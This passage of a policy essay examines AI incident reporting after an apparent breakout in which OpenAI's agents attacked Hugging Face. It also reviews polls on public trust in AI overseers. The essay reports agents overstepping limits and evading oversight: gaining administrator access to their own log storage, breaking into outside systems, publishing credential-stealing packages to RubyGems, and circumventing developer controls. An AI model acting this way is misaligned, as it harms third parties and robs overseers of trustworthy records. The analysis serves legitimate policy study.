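Some confidentiality is necessary because a report may describe a weakness that criminals could exploit. But California's rules also keep reports from people who could use them to prevent another incident. LawAI points out that the state has no authority to share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. The public will get only an annual summary without names, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of official reports. The nuclear industry's INPO also keeps its findings from the public, but it warns every plant.

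### Evidence that agents can change

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not tell developers what evidence to keep after an incident. The European code requires signatories to keep documentation for five years, but this will be of limited use if a company documents its conclusions and loses the raw data.

The OpenAI inquiry worked from imperfect records. When OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, some agents had already gained administrator access to the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none recorded when each action took place.

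After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had carried out most of the attack. This sensible precaution prevented the researchers from running the model again to see whether it would do the same under different instructions. A rule could require developers to preserve such a model and let investigators test it on isolated computers.

An ordinary duty not to destroy documents would also be too weak, because the agents under investigation may be able to edit the records. Developers should immediately send each log entry to storage that no agent can reach. They should also record the time of each action and keep the instructions and software settings for the test. LawAI recommends that California require companies to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which would let investigators return to it if a similar failure occurred later.

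### What companies choose to disclose

Companies will evidently admit some failures even when the law doesn't require it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In October, Anthropic published an account of visa forms that one of its models had filed during testing. Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI published incident reports in November.

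AI companies do not always admit incidents promptly. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed.

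Voluntary reports, like those pilots send to NASA, can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

### Which reforms would have helped

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, each addressing a weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

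| Recommendation | What went wrong in this case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California's threshold depended on actual harm or a judgement about catastrophe |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | An unreleased model carried out most of the attack |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents | OpenAI controlled the scope of the only outside inquiry |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | The public learned whose agents were responsible five days after Hugging Face announced the breach |
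| Specify what data developers must keep | Some records were incomplete or open to alteration |
| Test legal protection for companies that report early | Disclosure can attract investigations and lawsuits |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | The inquiry could not assess OpenAI's remedies |

The requirement for independent investigations would have made the most difference, because investigators could have examined the questions that OpenAI excluded. Tracing agents to their developers would have made the least difference here, since OpenAI identified itself within a week of that announcement. Tracing would matter more if a developer had not noticed its agent's attack or did not want to admit it.

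Near misses are the hardest to define. An agent that tries to open a forbidden file and fails is technically a near miss, and a large developer could have thousands every day. LawAI proposes that companies be required to report certain observable events even if nobody was harmed. Its list includes an autonomous cyberattack, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to unreleased model weights. This is better than asking companies to estimate catastrophic risk, although "circumvention" could still cover many trivial events. Developers could report those as monthly totals and send individual reports only when an agent reached a system outside the test.

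In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, wider incident reporting and mandatory outside checks, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The legislature had already passed two bills on AI auditors. One offers auditors an official credential and the other will require them to register from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois went further and made annual independent audits mandatory. An audit can check beforehand whether safeguards exist, but someone still has to investigate the incident when they fail.

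OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, though in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required annual outside audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, says it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether auditors would have spotted the danger.

### Who should investigate

Some reformers want a federal agency to investigate AI incidents, as the NTSB investigates air crashes. The case for a federal body is strong because state governments often lack the technical staff and security clearances for this work. Incidents also cross state borders, and a company should not have to give 50 investigators access to its systems.

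The powers that LawAI proposes for California's Office of Emergency Services would suit a federal agency too. The agency could demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Such an agency could have asked when OpenAI first noticed the problem and what managers did next. It should be separate from the officials who decide whether a model may launch, as the NTSB is from the FAA.

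A bill introduced in November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. The United States set up a similar board for cybersecurity in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts. In a 2024 report, the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email systems on a series of avoidable errors by the company. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for competitors of the firms under review. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

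A new board would need a legal right to obtain evidence, its own technical staff, and members whom the president could not dismiss during an inquiry. Without those protections, it could produce a good report on one incident but no longer exist when the next one happens.

Trump's AI task force has already told developers to disclose incidents immediately, which could get information to the government sooner than a new law would. But the instruction isn't legally binding, and a report to national security officials may never reach the public or the company the agents attacked.

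### AI beyond the largest developers

Most of these rules apply only to developers of the most capable models. Public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was trained with enough computing power to fall under SB 53. LawAI expects smaller models to overtake today's most capable ones as training becomes more efficient. It recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

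That would still leave out companies and research groups that build agents on somebody else's model. Epoch AI, for example, would not have to report an incident under SB 53 because it does not develop frontier models. A bank's software agent could also damage another company's systems without the model's developer knowing.

It would make more sense to base the reporting duty on what happened than on the computing power behind the model. Any organisation whose agent gained unauthorised access to an outside system could be required to send a one-page notice to the government and the victim. Detailed investigations and long-term storage of evidence could be limited to large developers and serious cases, so that a small firm would not need a compliance department to run an AI assistant.

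### Lawsuits and the incentive to stay silent

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could sue even though OpenAI did not have to report the incident to it.

The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside testing and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

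Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

Criminal law is just as uncertain. American hacking law generally requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when a company's agents break into a system against its wishes. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly allow such break-ins.

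Legal action can discourage companies from admitting failures. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $50 million if it became public, with $40 million in fines and $10 million in compensation to the victim. If the developer says nothing, somebody else has a 20% chance of finding out. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, so the expected cost of silence is about $10 million, a fifth of the cost of disclosure. The penalty for concealment would have to be $200 million to make the expected costs equal.

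The government could instead waive the fines for companies that report promptly. Reporting would then cost the developer $10 million, about the same as staying silent, and the victim would still receive compensation. Even a modest penalty for concealment would make reporting cheaper. The EU already tells developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not protect them from fines for what the report reveals.

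A waiver that covered everything could also make companies careless. The FAA does not protect pilots who break rules deliberately or whose mistakes cause an accident. By that standard, OpenAI would not deserve immunity for an attack that harmed another company, and California's lawsuit would not undermine a scheme for near misses. Protection matters most when an agent escapes from a test and nobody outside the company notices, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping this incident secret once Hugging Face had found the intruders.

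## Whom the public trusts to oversee AI

An AI investigator with strong legal powers would still need people to believe its findings. If they didn't, it could clear a safe system without reassuring anyone, or warn about a dangerous one without changing how people used it. Polls show that most people want somebody to oversee AI, but show much less clearly whom people would believe.

### The RAND survey

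*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results of a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults. RAND ran the survey online in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. It first asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have them "overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit. On a scale up to 10, 78% answered 6 or more and 48% answered 10.

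The 48% is the better measure of strong support. RAND's questions about American leadership in AI used a scale from 0 to 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, RAND, 2025). If this question did too, a 6 is only just above the midpoint. The phrase "responsible entity" is also hard to object to.

RAND then asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose one answer: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

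Sargent and colleagues treat people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion. But some of these people may have considered every institution on the list and trusted none. Such people would be harder for a good new institution to win over than people with no opinion.

Operating an AI system is also a different job from overseeing it. Someone who wanted companies to run their own models under a strict government inspector would have had to answer "private firms". Sargent and colleagues defend the wording by arguing that people find it easier to say who should run AI than to choose between abstract systems of governance. That may be true, but the answers still do not show whom people would trust as an inspector.

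Each extra point of importance that survey respondents gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Respondents who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but this concern had no clear association with support for multinational partnerships. Americans who worry about both safety and China may therefore find it hard to settle on one institution.

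### Experts, agencies and companies

Several other polls included independent experts, an option missing from RAND's list, and that option came first in each. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, in a survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety.

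| Poll | Job in question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Making decisions about AI | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Navigator Research | Regulating AI | 48% | 33% (a new agency) | 21% |
| Vigers and Lall | Testing AI before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Verasight | Settling a dispute about safety | Not offered | 49% | 16% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Gallup let people choose several testers, which raises every figure in its row. People may also be more willing to have experts test a model than decide what happens to it. That would match the usual division in risk governance between those who assess a risk and those who decide whether to accept it.

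Polls show low public trust in both elected officials and businesses on AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

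These opinions may be fairly new. In GovAI's (2019) survey, Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. Companies now rank below the government in all four polls in the table, although differences in wording rule out an exact comparison.

### Reviewing and blocking models

Verasight found that 89% of Americans supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That wording doesn't specify how serious the risk must be or who must find it, and lawmakers disagree about both.

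The question on independent review apparently had no "don't know" option, since support and opposition add up to 100%. When Verasight did offer one, many people chose it, including 35% who were unsure who should settle disputes about safety. The poll also asked whom people trusted more in a dispute between the government and Anthropic over whether a model was safe. The Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline six days before the poll began. On this question, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% trusted the government more and 14% Anthropic. Most people evidently support a power to block models but have not followed a real attempt to use one.

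Support can also depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that people were split when they had to choose between checking a product for child safety before launch and launching it sooner with continued monitoring. Support for international coordination on highly capable AI fell sharply when respondents were told that the United States would give up some control.

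Several of these pollsters have an interest in policy. Anthropic sells AI and has proposed mandatory independent testing, so a poll showing that people trust independent experts supports its proposal. Fathom is a non-profit that says its mission is to build a "governance architecture" for AI. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, and Navigator Research also publishes advice on political messaging. Such interests are more likely to influence which questions a pollster asks than to lead it to falsify the answers. The preference for independent experts is more credible because it appears in polls by organisations with different aims.

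### Views outside the United States

British polls also show strong support for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In a later poll by the institute, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. But 84% feared that the government, which would have to create the regulator, would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

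The institute campaigns for stricter rules. *Great (public) expectations*, by its staff member Parker (2025), uses its research to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". The research organisation NatCen found less agreement, with 58% of the British public saying an independent regulator should ensure AI is used safely. Adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies.

People can trust experts to check AI without wanting them to decide where it is used. In a November 2025 Opinium survey of 2,050 UK adults for the research foundation Nesta, 52% wanted the public to have a say before the public sector introduced AI, and only 20% wanted to leave these decisions to experts.

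International data mostly cover attitudes to AI in general rather than trust in those who oversee it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology best predicted a favourable answer, while the role of trust varied by country. Flanders and Nungsari point out that people might welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it, or because they distrust officials and hope a machine will do better. A country's enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether its people trust the regulators.

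### Workshops on an AI tool for social workers

A poll records what people think before they have learned much about a subject. Nesta gave people more time in 18 workshops with 137 participants, held in September and October 2025 and described in *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* A recruitment agency chose 101 of them to broadly reflect the UK population, and the other 36 were receiving social care. Each workshop lasted about three and a half hours, and participants earned £70 online or £90 in person.

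The groups considered Magic Notes, a tool by the British company Beam that records and transcribes a social worker's meetings and drafts summaries for the social worker to check. They watched videos about the tool, discussed its risks and safeguards, and answered questions along the way. By the end, 74% of the 101 members of the general public thought the benefits outweighed the risks. 47% were concerned about inaccuracy, and some doubted that overworked staff would check the summaries.

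Nesta asked whether the tool's benefits outweighed its risks only after people had learned about it, so the 74% does not show whether support rose. TechRound presented that figure beside 13% from before the discussion, as if it had, but the 13% was the share of people satisfied with existing social care.

Nesta properly measured one change: the share of participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes an earlier pilot in which 144 people assessed Consult, a government tool for analysing responses to public consultations. Trust also rose in that pilot, by 11 points, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*, but only 60% felt positive about Consult, compared with 83% for Magic Notes. The workshops therefore do not seem to produce the same level of approval for every tool.

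It is less certain that the extra trust lasts, because Nesta measured it at the end of the same session and reported no follow-up. Nesta also had no comparison group that watched the videos without the discussion, so the videos alone may have caused the rise. The videos' information came mostly from Beam's own testing and from surveys and interviews in council pilots, and Beam reviewed the scripts. An independent expert did assess the information. The participants started out somewhat more trusting than the public in Nesta's national poll, where the figure was 40%.

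Nesta says the developers of both tools accepted all the recommendations the public made in the workshops, which for Beam included more training and features that encourage social workers to check summaries carefully. However, more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes, so participants could improve how councils used the tool but were too late to advise against trying it. Several groups said the discussion should have come first.

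### Citizens' assemblies

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The organisers chose 60 people at random after sending 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). Random selection makes it hard for lobbyists to get their own people onto the panel, but only people willing to give up three weekends could take part.

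The panel agreed on nine messages about the future of AI, covering subjects from the economy to human relationships. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes them as a general direction to follow rather than specific measures. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the participants presented the messages on 25 May, and the prime minister said it was now up to politicians to continue the work.

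EU governments had given the AI Act their final approval four days earlier, so the messages came too late to affect it. Later decisions are also hard to trace to the messages. Democracy Technologies says the panel, like most citizens' assemblies, was not designed to feed directly into legislation.

Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, was similarly vague about how it would use the views from its own online assembly on AI in 2024, saying that they would provide "important references" for policy. This promise does not oblige a minister to explain why if the government ignores a recommendation.

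In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. Such assemblies would have more influence if ministers had to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date, as American agencies must respond to recommendations from the NTSB, which investigates air crashes.

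### Experiments on audits and certification

Supporters of audits often assume that audits will make people trust AI more. The British experiment on AI in public offices varied warnings about AI but not the safeguards, so it did not test this assumption.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a survey of 302 people, labels certifying that a system was trustworthy increased people's trust and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. By contrast, *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (Kleizen and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which information about legal, ethical and technical safeguards in government AI projects had little or no effect on trust. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy predicted their answers much better than this information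 did.

One possible explanation is that an outside certificate is more convincing than a government's description of its own precautions, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test that. Two studies are also weak evidence for a claim that so much policy relies on. Surveys are far more common than experiments in this field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 12.4% used survey experiments on any aspect of the subject.

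A label can also raise trust regardless of how good the audit behind it was. A fairer test would show people both sound and worthless certificates and measure whether they can tell them apart.

### Why a real body might be less popular

The phrase "independent experts" already includes the quality that people want in an overseer, so respondents can imagine careful scientists with no ties to anyone. But someone has to fund a real oversight body and appoint its director. If politicians or AI companies do this, the body depends on people whom much of the public distrusts.

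In a Navigator Research poll, 48% of respondents chose independent experts among their three most trusted regulators of AI, but only 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Yet such an agency would employ experts, and it could have legal powers that outside experts lack.

A real oversight body also has to make decisions, and customers will complain if it blocks a useful model, while it will share the blame if it approves one that later causes harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost public confidence after Three Mile Island, while Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, is highly trusted. A poll cannot predict which of these an AI regulator would resemble, because people have not yet seen how it behaves.

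Pollsters could better measure public trust in AI oversight by describing a specific body and randomly varying who pays for it, who appoints its members and whether it can block a model. Once a body exists, they could question the same people before and after its first controversial decision, as researchers in Denmark did when the country paused AstraZeneca's vaccine.
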